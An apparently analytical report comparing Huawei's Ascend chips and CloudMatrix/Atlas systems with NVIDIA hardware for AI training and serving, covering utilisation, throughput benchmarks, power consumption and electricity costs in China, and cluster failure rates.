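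Writing better programs for these operations is harder on Ascend chips than on NVIDIA's, because engineers have shared much less code for Huawei's programming platform than for CUDA, NVIDIA's equivalent. Language models therefore have less to learn from. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent that rewrites the slowest programs, tests each version on the chip and keeps the ones that run faster. A mathematical solver gives the agent a good starting point by working out how to divide the data among the chip's small internal memories.

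If pre-training could run at the same 34.2% utilization, each 910C would do about 267 teraFLOP of useful arithmetic per second. At that speed, pre-training V4-Pro would take about 4,700 chips running without interruption for three months. That is about 0.3% of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so a chip shortage alone does not explain why DeepSeek would train V4 on NVIDIA hardware. However, the post-training run was much smaller and does not show that Ascend chips could sustain this speed for months.

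DeepSeek may soon try again to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which already run its existing models. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a November 2026 report in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet, which cites several unnamed industry sources. DeepSeek has not yet shown that it can train a new model on these chips, and the report gives no chip count or size for the run.

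### Other models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei reportedly pre-trained openPangu-2.0-Pro, a 2026 model with 505 billion parameters, on about 34 trillion tokens using only Ascend 910Bs. That would have taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used but less than half as much as Pangu Ultra. The new model needed less compute than Pangu Ultra despite training on far more text because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

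Other Chinese developers are also trying domestic chips for training. The models covered in Shen's article include GLM-Image, which generates images, and a preview version of LongCat-2.0 from the delivery company Meituan. These efforts suggest that companies other than Huawei can use such hardware. They are weaker evidence of how far training on it can scale, because a model can count as "trained on local chips" when only its post-training used them.

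### Google's and Amazon's chips

Some companies train on chips that are individually slower than NVIDIA's best for reasons other than export controls. Google, for example, has long relied on large numbers of TPUs, which it designs itself. It trained PaLM, a dense model, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, and the company's 2022 PaLM paper reports 46% utilisation. Each TPU v4 has a BF16 peak of 275 teraFLOP/s, slightly less than the Ascend 910B's. Google had designed its chips and software to work together and had years of experience with both.

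Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts. If Huawei's figure of over 52% for Pangu Ultra is comparable, Huawei used its slower chips more fully than Google or Meta used theirs. This is plausible for a dense model. Huawei's network between servers was somewhat faster relative to peak compute, at roughly 60 to 80 gigabytes per second for each petaFLOP/s, compared with about 50 for Meta's. Fernandez and colleagues also found higher utilisation on A100s than on the faster H100s.

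Amazon's use of its Trainium chips is the closest parallel to Huawei's strategy. In an early published run, Amazon's engineers used 4,096 first-generation Trainium chips to train HLAT, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, on 1.8 trillion tokens. Training the largest model took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of Pangu Ultra's compute.

Amazon has since built a much larger cluster. In October 2025, it announced that nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were in operation for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each chip has a BF16 peak of about 0.67 petaFLOP/s, compared with 0.78 for Huawei's Ascend 910C. The cluster's peak is about 330 exaFLOP/s, more than 100 times that of the 8,192 chips that trained Pangu Ultra. We can't tell from the number of chips how fully they are used or how many work on a single training run, and Anthropic also uses TPUs and NVIDIA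 chips. But Anthropic, a leading developer with access to stronger chips, has chosen to build much of its computing capacity from chips no faster than Huawei's.

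## How well do clusters of weaker chips serve finished models?

Weaker chips are at less of a disadvantage when serving finished models than when training new ones. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and Huawei's chips are closer to NVIDIA's in bandwidth than in arithmetic. The Ascend 950DT has about a fifth of a Blackwell's peak FP8 compute but half its memory bandwidth.

### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

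Serving a request begins with prefill, when the model processes the prompt. The chips' arithmetic speed usually limits this phase. The chips compute keys and values for every prompt token and store them in memory as the KV cache, because the attention layers need them again for each later token.

Memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of decode, the phase that generates the answer, because the chips have to read the weights and the request's KV cache for each token. Serving many users together lets them share each read of the weights, but each user adds a separate cache to store and read, so memory capacity limits how many users the chips can serve at once.

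Huawei plans to keep making separate chips for the two phases. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, the 960PR, due in 2027, will match the 960DT's FP8 speed but have only a quarter of its memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth adds up across chips, and a mixture-of-experts model is easy to divide among them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, has 58 mixture-of-experts layers with 256 experts each. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, which take up 44 megabytes at one byte per weight. Each of the two dies in an Ascend 910C can read about 1.6 terabytes per second. If a die holds eight experts per layer, it needs 13 milliseconds to read 20 gigabytes of expert weights at each step of generation. If it holds only one per layer, it reads 2.6 gigabytes in 1.6 milliseconds.

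A developer with many modest chips can generate text quickly by giving each chip very few experts. But the chips must exchange tokens in every layer, so this approach needs fast links among hundreds of chips.

### How CloudMatrix-Infer works

Huawei and SiliconFlow built CloudMatrix-Infer to serve DeepSeek-R1 in this way on the CloudMatrix 384. Zuo and colleagues tested it on 256 of the system's 384 chips, with 96 in a prefill pool, in six groups of 16, and the other 160 in a decode pool. Separate pools keep long prompts from interrupting other users' answers, and the operator can move chips between pools as demand changes.

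A third pool, made from the main memory of all the servers, stores KV caches from earlier requests. If a user continues a conversation, the prefill chips fetch the cache for the old text and process only the new part. In most clusters, fetching a cache from another server is slow, so the software tries to send each user back to the server that already has it. This can overload some servers while others sit idle. On CloudMatrix, any chip can read the shared memory quickly over the Unified Bus, the system's scale-up network, so the software can send a request to any free chip. Reusing 90% of the prompt made prefill 2.28 times as fast as without caching. Using the Unified Bus instead of the ordinary data-centre network raised prefill speed by up to 52%.

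After prefill, the system sends the request's KV cache to the decode pool. The pool's 160 chips contain 320 dies, and each die holds one expert per layer. Of the 320 dies, 256 hold the model's distinct experts and 32 hold extra copies of heavily used experts to spread the load. The other 32 hold copies of the shared expert, which processes every token. DeepSeek's own service on H800s spreads the experts over 144 chips, each with two ordinary experts and the shared one.

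The dies write activations directly into one another's memory, which avoids the startup delay of the chip's usual copying engine. They also convert the activations to 8-bit numbers before sending them, which cuts each message from 14 kilobytes to 7.5. In groups of 256 dies, sending tokens to the experts took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on H800s, and returning the results took 149, compared with 360 on the H800s.

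To hide the remaining delay, CloudMatrix-Infer splits the users into two small batches. While one batch goes through attention, the other goes through the experts, and then they swap. Two-thirds of each die's matrix units work on attention and one-third on the experts, so both parts take about 600 microseconds per layer. This overlap raised decode speed by 6% to 9%. SGLang, an open-source serving program, reportedly gained 35% from the same idea on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to the Unified Bus, which leaves less delay to hide.

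The system also uses a small extra module to predict the next token, and the main model checks the prediction during its next step. If 70% of the predictions are right, as Zuo and colleagues assumed, each step yields 1.7 tokens on average. A step takes about 44% longer because the chips process two tokens per user, so the net gain in throughput is about 18% at the batch size they used.

Most of the matrix multiplications use INT8, a format for 8-bit whole numbers that the 910C handles about twice as fast as BF16. The chip's lack of FP8 therefore matters much less in serving than in training. On 16 benchmarks, the INT8 model scored about as well as DeepSeek's official service. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it got 71.7% right and the official service got 71.8%.

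### The results on DeepSeek-R1

The table compares CloudMatrix-Infer with published results that Zuo and colleagues collected for NVIDIA chips. The tests used prompts of about 4,000 tokens, while the live service's context averaged about 5,000 tokens during decode.

| System | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Decode, tokens/s per chip | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix-Infer, Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49 ms |
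| SGLang, H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 | about 56 ms |
| DeepSeek's live service, H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 | about 50 ms |
| DeepSeek's test profile, H800 | 7,839 | 2,325 | about 50 ms |

Huawei's headline prefill figure is higher, at 6,688 tokens per second, but it is a projection that assumes every expert gets an equal share of the work. SGLang would reach 7,417 under the same assumption. DeepSeek's test profile may also reflect a nearly equal split of work.

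Each 910C therefore came within about 10% of an H100 in both phases, although its BF16 peak is a fifth lower. It beat the H800 only when compared with the H800's average speed over real traffic in DeepSeek's live service, and a controlled test should produce higher speeds than such an average. In DeepSeek's own test, the H800 generated 20% more tokens per second than the 910C.

Text length and response time both affect these figures. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, CloudMatrix-Infer generated 2,733 tokens per second per chip. When Zuo and colleagues required each token within 15 milliseconds, each chip could serve only eight users instead of 96, and its output fell 72%, from 1,943 tokens per second to 538. Each user received text about three times as fast.

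SGLang's own developers reported higher decode speeds with shorter prompts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for a server of eight H100s, or about 2,790 per chip, with 2,000-token prompts. CloudMatrix-Infer generated 2,360 tokens per second per chip with prompts of about that length. However, LMSYS gives its figure without a limit on the time per token, and looser limits allow larger batches.

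Zuo and colleagues tested the two phases separately, so their results don't give the throughput of a complete service. At the measured rates, the 96 prefill chips could process about 133 prompts of 4,096 tokens each per second. That would keep the 160 decode chips busy only if the answers averaged about 2,300 tokens. For shorter answers, the operator would have to move chips from decode to prefill.

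### Tokens per second per TFLOP/s

Huawei bases its claim to beat NVIDIA on a different measure, each chip's tokens per second divided by its peak 8-bit compute in TFLOP/s. By this measure, CloudMatrix-Infer scores 1.29 in decode, against 1.10 for SGLang on the H100 and 0.93 to 1.17 for DeepSeek on the H800. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* quotes a Huawei scientist who said that the paper was meant to build confidence in Chinese chips.

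The measure is utilisation in other units. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which takes 74 billion operations, or 0.074 TFLOP. Leaving out the comparisons between tokens in attention,

utilisation ≈ 0.074 × tokens per second per TFLOP/s

In prefill, CloudMatrix-Infer's measured score of 3.76 corresponds to 28% utilisation, and SGLang's 3.18 to 24%. Prefill needs the chips' arithmetic capacity, so the comparison is fair, and it suggests that Huawei's software uses its chips well.

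In decode, the same formula gives about 10% for CloudMatrix-Infer and 7% to 9% for the NVIDIA systems. Dividing by peak compute lowers NVIDIA's scores by counting arithmetic units that decode hardly uses. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, switching off half of a chip's arithmetic units would double its score without increasing the number of users it serves.

The next table compares decode speeds by four measures. The figures per terabyte of bandwidth use 3.2 terabytes per second for the 910C, from Tan (2025), *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, and the commonly reported 3.35 for both NVIDIA chips.

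| Decode, tokens per second | CloudMatrix-Infer, 910C | SGLang, H100 | DeepSeek live, H800 | DeepSeek test, H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 | 2,325 |
| Per TFLOP/s of 8-bit peak | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| Per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 607 | 648 | 552 | 694 |
| Per watt (rough) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

CloudMatrix-Infer comes first only per TFLOP/s. Per unit of bandwidth, it is 6% behind SGLang and 13% behind DeepSeek's test. The figures per watt are the least certain because none of the tests measured power. They are based on Tom's Hardware's figure of 559 kilowatts for the CloudMatrix 384, divided among its chips, and an assumed 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight H100s or H800s, which is the usual maximum rating for NVIDIA's H100 server. Only the CloudMatrix figure includes the network between servers, so the comparison favours NVIDIA.

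Bandwidth is an imperfect measure too. With 96 users per chip, the arithmetic in DeepSeek-R1's attention layers can also become a bottleneck. In late 2025, vLLM's developers reported that their open-source serving program, another alternative to SGLang, processed about 2,200 tokens per second per H200 for a DeepSeek model. That is barely more than SGLang's result on the H100, although the H200 has 43% more bandwidth. The test conditions may have differed.

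None of these baselines includes the NVL72. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists 486,141 tokens per second for one NVL72 rack running DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. That is about 6,750 per chip, or 3.5 times CloudMatrix-Infer's main result. If a full CloudMatrix 384 kept the same split between its pools, it would have 240 decode chips and generate about 466,000 tokens per second, or 656,000 with the shorter texts. One CloudMatrix may therefore serve roughly as many users as one NVL72, or somewhat more, while using about four times the power. The comparison is rough because the texts and time limits differed.

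NVIDIA's results have also improved quickly. Its GB300 racks, which use a newer version of Blackwell, reached about 8,660 tokens per second per chip in April 2026. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习产品性能中心* reports that this is up to 2.7 times the result from six months earlier, mostly because of better software.

### DeepSeek's live service on Ascend chips

In December 2026, DeepSeek published the first detailed figures from a large live service running on Huawei's newer chips. It released the Ascend version of DeepInfer, its serving software, with about two hours of data from its V4.1 Flash model, according to World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. The data compare Huawei's 950DT with an Nvidia Blackwell system.

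| | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell | Ascend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak compute (FP8, dense) | 1.03 PFLOP/s | 4.5–5.0 PFLOP/s | 21–23% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 50% |
| Prefill, tokens/s per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Decode, tokens/s per chip | – | – | 42% (or 30%) |
| Revenue per chip-hour | $17.60 | $47.50 | 37% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | – |

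The prefill row and the lower decode figure come from TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, which gives no source for them. It puts decode at 30% when response times are equal, while World Journal gives 42% without stating this condition. The revenue figures are based on the same prices for both systems, so they reflect how much work each chip does in prefill and decode combined.

By these figures, replacing one Blackwell takes two to three 950DTs in decode and about three in prefill. Matching Blackwell's FP8 peak would take between four and five. As with CloudMatrix-Infer, the Ascend chip does well per TFLOP/s but delivers only 60% to 84% of Blackwell's output per unit of bandwidth.

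Spreading the experts over more chips also seems to have helped. TecnoAndroid reports that decode speed rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second per chip after DeepSeek improved its software and spread the experts over 64 chips instead of 32. The chips are grouped in supernodes of 128. DeepSeek had also rewritten its matrix multiplication library for Ascend and claims it reaches up to 99.8% of the 950DT's BF16 peak, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). That figure applies to single multiplications under favourable conditions, and a complete service runs much less efficiently.

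The short wait for the first token depends on caching. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* gives an average prompt of 98,000 tokens, which a single 950DT would take almost four seconds to read at the rate in the table. But TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek's cache holds 97.2% of what the chips need. If that applies to these prompts, the chip would read only about 2,700 new tokens per prompt, which would take a tenth of a second.

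It is unclear whether the Ascend chips are also cheaper to run. Tenny Song, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, estimated a gross margin of about 80% for the service DeepSeek runs on them, but cautioned that DeepSeek may pay less for the chips than other companies. Lianhe Zaobao notes that DeepSeek has not disclosed what it pays for chips, electricity or maintenance.

Outsiders cannot easily check the results. The released code lacks the cache system, load balancing and the software that runs the two phases on separate chips, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. A smaller company would also need a large cluster. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* puts the smallest efficient setup at 64 chips for each phase. Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports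 that the release supports both Blackwell and Ascend 950 chips. Others could therefore at least compare the basic programs.

Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, independently tested the earlier DeepSeek-V4 on the 950DT. They say V4 was partly designed for serving on Ascend chips, so models designed only for NVIDIA's hardware may run less well on Ascend. The methods are spreading beyond Huawei and DeepSeek. SGLang's documentation now includes a setup for DeepSeek-R1 on 32 Ascend cards, with separate phases, INT8 and a target of 20 milliseconds per token.

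### Why serving capacity counts for training

Serving speed also affects how fast a developer can train a model with reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, which is the same work as serving users. A program or another model then scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes 6. If a developer trains once on every token it generates, generation is therefore a quarter of the arithmetic. It takes a larger share of the chips' time because they do it less efficiently. A 910C generates 1,943 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1. The Shenzhen team's utilisation implies a training rate of 267 teraFLOP/s for V4-Pro. If the chip could train R1 at that rate, it would process about 1,200 tokens per second, and generation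 would take 38% of the total chip time. At a setting that gives faster responses, the chip generates only 538 tokens per second, and generation would take 69%. The share rises if the developer discards some of the answers.

A developer can run generation and training on different chips, because the generated text is small and easy to send. The training chips have to send updated weights to the generating chips regularly, which for R1 means 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Developers also have to watch for differences in arithmetic. If the generating chips use INT8 and the training chips use BF16, the answers come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

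This division suits a developer with a limited supply of NVIDIA chips. A 950DT does 30% to 42% of a Blackwell's work in decode, but only about a fifth in training if both run at the same utilisation. Using Ascend chips for generation therefore frees more Blackwell time than using the same number for training. Faster generation doesn't directly help pre-training, because the model learns from existing text. Song expects large pre-training runs to keep relying on foreign chips.

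## How much more electricity do weaker chips need?

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses about 2.3 times as much power as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 for the same peak compute, and the gap is wider for the two companies' 2026 systems. At Chinese prices, the extra electricity adds only about 5% to the cost of using the hardware. Power becomes an obstacle when a developer needs several hundred megawatts at one site, because getting a grid connection that large can take years, even in China.

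### Power per unit of compute

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the power draw of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 at 559 kilowatts and NVIDIA's NVL72 at 145 kilowatts, including networking and storage. Dividing by peak BF16 compute gives 1.87 watts per teraFLOP/s for the CloudMatrix and 0.81 for the NVL72. Since a watt is a joule per second, the systems use 1.87 and 0.81 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP at peak speed.

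Patel and colleagues give a ratio of 2.5 in their text and 2.6 in their subtitle. They use the same peak compute, so the disagreement is about power. In the text, they put CloudMatrix's power draw at 4.1 times the NVL72's. If CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts, the NVIDIA rack would draw about 136 kilowatts, whereas a ratio of 2.6 would imply about 129. They may have counted less of the equipment around the rack. Tom's Hardware relied on the same analysts' work, so the two ratios are not independent, and both seem to rest on estimates rather than measurements.

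The electricity penalty is smaller for work that depends on memory, such as serving a finished model, than for training. Tom's Hardware calculates that CloudMatrix needs 1.8 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.1 times as much per unit of memory capacity.

Chinese developers cannot legally buy the NVL72, and for many of them the alternative was NVIDIA's weakened H20. TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* reports industry experts' estimate that Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more power than the H20, but doesn't specify for what work.

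### Where the extra power goes

Part of the difference comes from older transistors. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy in proportion to its capacitance and the square of its voltage. Newer manufacturing processes reduce the capacitance and often the voltage. The Ascend 910C is made on a 7-nanometre-class process, Blackwell on a newer one, and Rubin on a 3-nanometre one.

Huawei's system also has to power more memory per unit of arithmetic. The 910C and the Blackwell chip both have eight stacks of HBM, but the 910C is less than a third as fast. Huawei therefore needs to power about ten stacks per petaFLOP/s, compared with about three for NVIDIA.

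Optical links are the third cause. The table shows two sets of estimates for the energy needed to move one bit, including the energy used by the circuits in the chips at either end. The first set is from *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026), and the second is from *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025). Bernadskiy and colleagues work for Lightmatter, which sells a competing kind of optics.

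| Type of link | Kohli and Teissier (pJ per bit) | Bernadskiy and colleagues (pJ per bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copper, up to about 1 metre | 5 | about 5 |
| Optics built into the chip's package | 8 | 12 |
| Pluggable optical module without a signal processor | 10 | 13 |
| Pluggable optical module with a signal processor | 13.5 | 21 |

CloudMatrix uses modules without a signal processor, so the chips have to clean up the signal. At 400 gigabits per second each, the system's 6,912 modules can carry about 2,760 terabits per second. One picojoule per bit equals one watt for each terabit per second, so at 10 to 13 picojoules per bit the links would use 28 to 36 kilowatts, or 5% to 6% of the system's power. Tom's Hardware rates the modules at 800 gigabits per second, which would double this share, but the lower rate fits the published wiring.

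If copper could span the same distances, it would save 14 to 22 kilowatts and reduce the ratio between the two systems from 2.3 to about 2.2. Most of the gap must therefore come from the chips, their memory and other equipment, such as host processors and switches. The 5% to 6% excludes the switch chips, so the network's full share is higher.

Optics would have used a larger share of the power in NVIDIA's rack. According to Bernadskiy and colleagues, NVIDIA said that pluggable modules would have used 20 kilowatts of a 120-kilowatt rack. Each Blackwell chip has more than twice the link speed of a 910C, and the estimate is consistent with modules that contain signal processors. Huawei's newer chips also have much faster links, so optics matter more to their power use. Huawei's claimed saving from near-package optics in its Ascend 960 supernode works out to 134 watts per chip.

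### The gap in 2026

The next table compares CloudMatrix and the NVL72 with their successors. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists about 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* lists about 230 kilowatts for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 at the highest power setting. In its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the server maker Supermicro sizes its cooling for a similar load, 227 kilowatts per rack.

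| System | Power (kW) | Watts per TFLOP/s, BF16 | Watts per TFLOP/s, 8-bit | Watts per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 559 | 1.87 | about 1 (INT8) | 455 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 145 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 252 |
| Atlas 950, one cabinet | about 100 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 391 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | about 230 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 166 |

By these figures, Huawei's disadvantage has grown from 2.3-fold to fourfold in BF16, and from about 2.4-fold to ninefold in 8-bit formats. The BF16 gap grew entirely because Huawei's newer system needs more power per unit of compute than CloudMatrix did. The 950DT does less BF16 arithmetic than the 910C but draws about as much power.

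NVIDIA's chips hardly improved in BF16 either. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that Rubin's matrix units are twice as wide as Blackwell's only for FP8 and FP4.

The Atlas figures could be too high or too low. If 100 kilowatts is the cabinet's maximum, it normally draws less. But the figure leaves out the separate communication cabinets, one for every four compute cabinets. Owners of NVIDIA's Rubin racks can also choose a lower power setting, at which a rack draws about 190 kilowatts. Chu and colleagues report that the highest setting raises the rack's power by 20% but its speed by much less, so the efficiency gap would be wider at the lower setting.

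Projections for a real site show the same trend. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses 170 megawatts to run Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs with the combined 8-bit compute of about 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For a planned building with 950DTs, Epoch AI's projections imply about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 70% more.

### What the electricity costs

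The energy for a training run is

energy = FLOP × watts per FLOP/s of peak compute ÷ utilisation

A run of 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation would therefore use about 173 gigawatt-hours on CloudMatrix systems and 75 on NVL72 racks. Finishing it in three months would require 143 CloudMatrix systems, with about 55,000 chips drawing 80 megawatts in total, or 238 NVL72 racks, with about 17,000 chips drawing 35 megawatts. The formula assumes that chips draw full power even while they wait for data, which is a reasonable approximation because Fernandez and colleagues found that power per chip hardly fell when utilisation did.

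Cooling and losses in the building's electrical equipment add to the electricity use. Operators measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. At an assumed PUE of 1.25, the run would take 216 gigawatt-hours on CloudMatrix and 93 on NVL72. The real difference could be larger. CloudMatrix's high power draw makes it harder to cool, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*.

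Tom's Hardware gives a price of $56 per megawatt-hour for some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, the electricity would cost $12.1 million on CloudMatrix and $5.2 million on NVL72, a difference of $6.9 million.

The hardware costs far more than the extra electricity. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Horinger site at $6.4 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, the 80-megawatt cluster for this run would cost about $3 billion. If the cluster lasts five years, three months of use accounts for about $150 million of that cost. The extra electricity adds less than 5% to that $150 million.

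The newer systems raise the electricity bill but don't change this conclusion. In BF16, the same run would use 298 gigawatt-hours on Atlas 950 cabinets and 74 on Vera Rubin racks, before cooling. With cooling, the difference is 280 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $16 million. In FP8, the difference would cost about $10 million.

Some Chinese data centres pay even less. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc bùng nổ năng lượng nhằm san lấp khoảng cách AI*, citing Nikkei Asia, puts their price at about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price. At those prices, powering and cooling the CloudMatrix run would cost a Chinese developer $6.5 million, while the same run on NVL72 racks would cost an American developer $8.4 million.

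Local governments also subsidise the power. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the subsidies cut bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that use domestic chips. According to TechChannel News, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer the subsidies and exclude data centres that use foreign chips. Half-price electricity would bring CloudMatrix's bill to within 16% of an unsubsidised NVL72's for the same peak compute.

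The subsidies suggest that power costs matter to operators. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, relays a report that the subsidies came after several technology companies complained to regulators about the higher cost of using domestic chips. Power can cost little compared with the hardware and still matter to a company that serves models at a thin margin.

### Is China short of chips but not of power?

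Patel and colleagues argue that the supply of silicon, not power, limits China's AI industry, and data on generation support them. The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union has in total. Two-thirds of this is to come from renewable sources, and wind and solar plants produce well below their rated capacity on average, so average output will rise by less than 1,500 gigawatts.

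Huawei's chips would use a small share of China's electricity. The 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would draw 2.3 gigawatts, or 2.9 with cooling, if each used 1.56 kilowatts, the power per chip in an Atlas 950 cabinet. Running and cooling all of them for a year would take about 26 billion kilowatt-hours, or 0.25% of the electricity China generated in 2025.

China's government is planning for much higher electricity demand. DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026) reports that the energy plan for 2026 to 2030 is the country's first to include AI's power needs. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* reports that China's computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and that the National Energy Administration expects them to use 800 billion by 2030. If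 all of that increase went to Ascend chips, it could power about 37 million of them, or 25 times Huawei's expected output for 2026.

The best evidence against the claim concerns the grid. Wang Zesen, a researcher at the power grid operator for northern Hebei, told Yicai Global that connecting a data centre to a substation of 220 kilovolts or more takes at least three to five years. Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years each, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a new site could be finished a year or more before it has enough power. Data centres already use more than 10% of the electricity in Wang's area, but less than 2% nationally.

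Wang also warned that large data centres can make the grid less stable. In August, though, 11 computing centres in northern Hebei freed up more than 100 megawatts within about ten minutes during an evening peak. Data centres can do this by postponing work that isn't urgent, but a training run takes longer to finish if it has to slow down or stop.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by choosing where to build. Training doesn't need to be close to users. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* describes a national project that moves less urgent computing to central and western regions. Inner Mongolia, where Huawei built Horinger, encourages data centres to pair with renewable power plants.

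David Fishman, an analyst at the consultancy Lantau Group, told Nikkei Asia that power supply would not limit China's data-centre plans, because the state controls the power companies. Wang's account is consistent with this for the country as a whole, but it means that a developer who wants a very large cluster in one place has to arrange the power connection years before the chips arrive.

### When power becomes the limit

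The table shows how much power a three-month run would need at 30% utilisation, including 25% for cooling and electrical losses.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Ascend 910Cs | Power with CloudMatrix | Power with GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 55,000 | 0.1 GW | 0.04 GW |
| 10^27 | 550,000 | 1.0 GW | 0.43 GW |
| 10^28 | 5.5 million | 10 GW | 4.3 GW |

The Horinger site could already power the first of these runs. The second would need about 800 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is more than twice the 351 megawatts that Epoch AI projects for Horinger's computing equipment in early 2028. A Chinese developer with enough chips would therefore probably exceed a single site's power supply somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, unless it had arranged a gigawatt connection in advance or could split the run between sites. At 10^28 FLOP, the developer would run out of chips before power.

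Huawei plans clusters of this size. The Atlas 950 SuperCluster will have more than 500,000 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). Its compute cabinets alone would draw about 780 megawatts, compared with about 190 megawatts for Rubin racks with the same peak BF16 performance.

Making up for weaker chips by using more of them makes much less sense in countries where power is scarce. American data centres used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 and could use 11.8% by 2030, according to a national laboratory's estimate cited in Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*. Their power supply could fall 44 gigawatts short by 2028, according to VietTimes. The Straits Times, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies.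 Huawei is also offering the Atlas 950 in Europe, where buyers would face similar delays.

When a site's power supply is fixed, energy efficiency determines how much compute it can run. With 100 megawatts, including cooling, a developer could run about 800 Atlas 950 cabinets, with a BF16 peak of 25 exaFLOP/s. Supermicro plans for 1,152 Rubin chips per five megawatts, which gives 92 exaFLOP/s for 100 megawatts. NVIDIA advertises 160 exaFLOP/s, but that figure depends on its MaxLPS power-management method, which NVIDIA projects can fit up to 40% more Rubin chips into a data centre.

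## How much computing time do failures and immature software take back?

A cluster of weaker chips has more parts than a stronger cluster with the same peak compute, so it breaks down more often. With about 30,000 weaker chips, the extra failures waste around 3% of the compute if the cluster recovers quickly, but about a quarter if it uses slow default software. Immature software also wastes compute between failures because the chips run less efficiently.

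### Why one failure stops the whole run

If one chip fails, the next all-reduce that needs its values cannot finish, and all the other chips wait. The failed chip's slice of the weights and optimizer data is also lost. Developers therefore regularly save the model's state in checkpoints. After a failure, they replace the broken part, load the latest checkpoint on every chip and repeat the work done since it was saved.

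The failure rates of the parts add up. If each chip, with its share of the servers and network, causes one failure every M hours on average, then

mean time between failures = M ÷ number of chips

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses Meta's training of Llama 3.1 to estimate that a single chip runs for an average of about 50,000 hours, almost six years, between failures. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would run for about two days between failures, and a cluster of 100,000 chips for half an hour.

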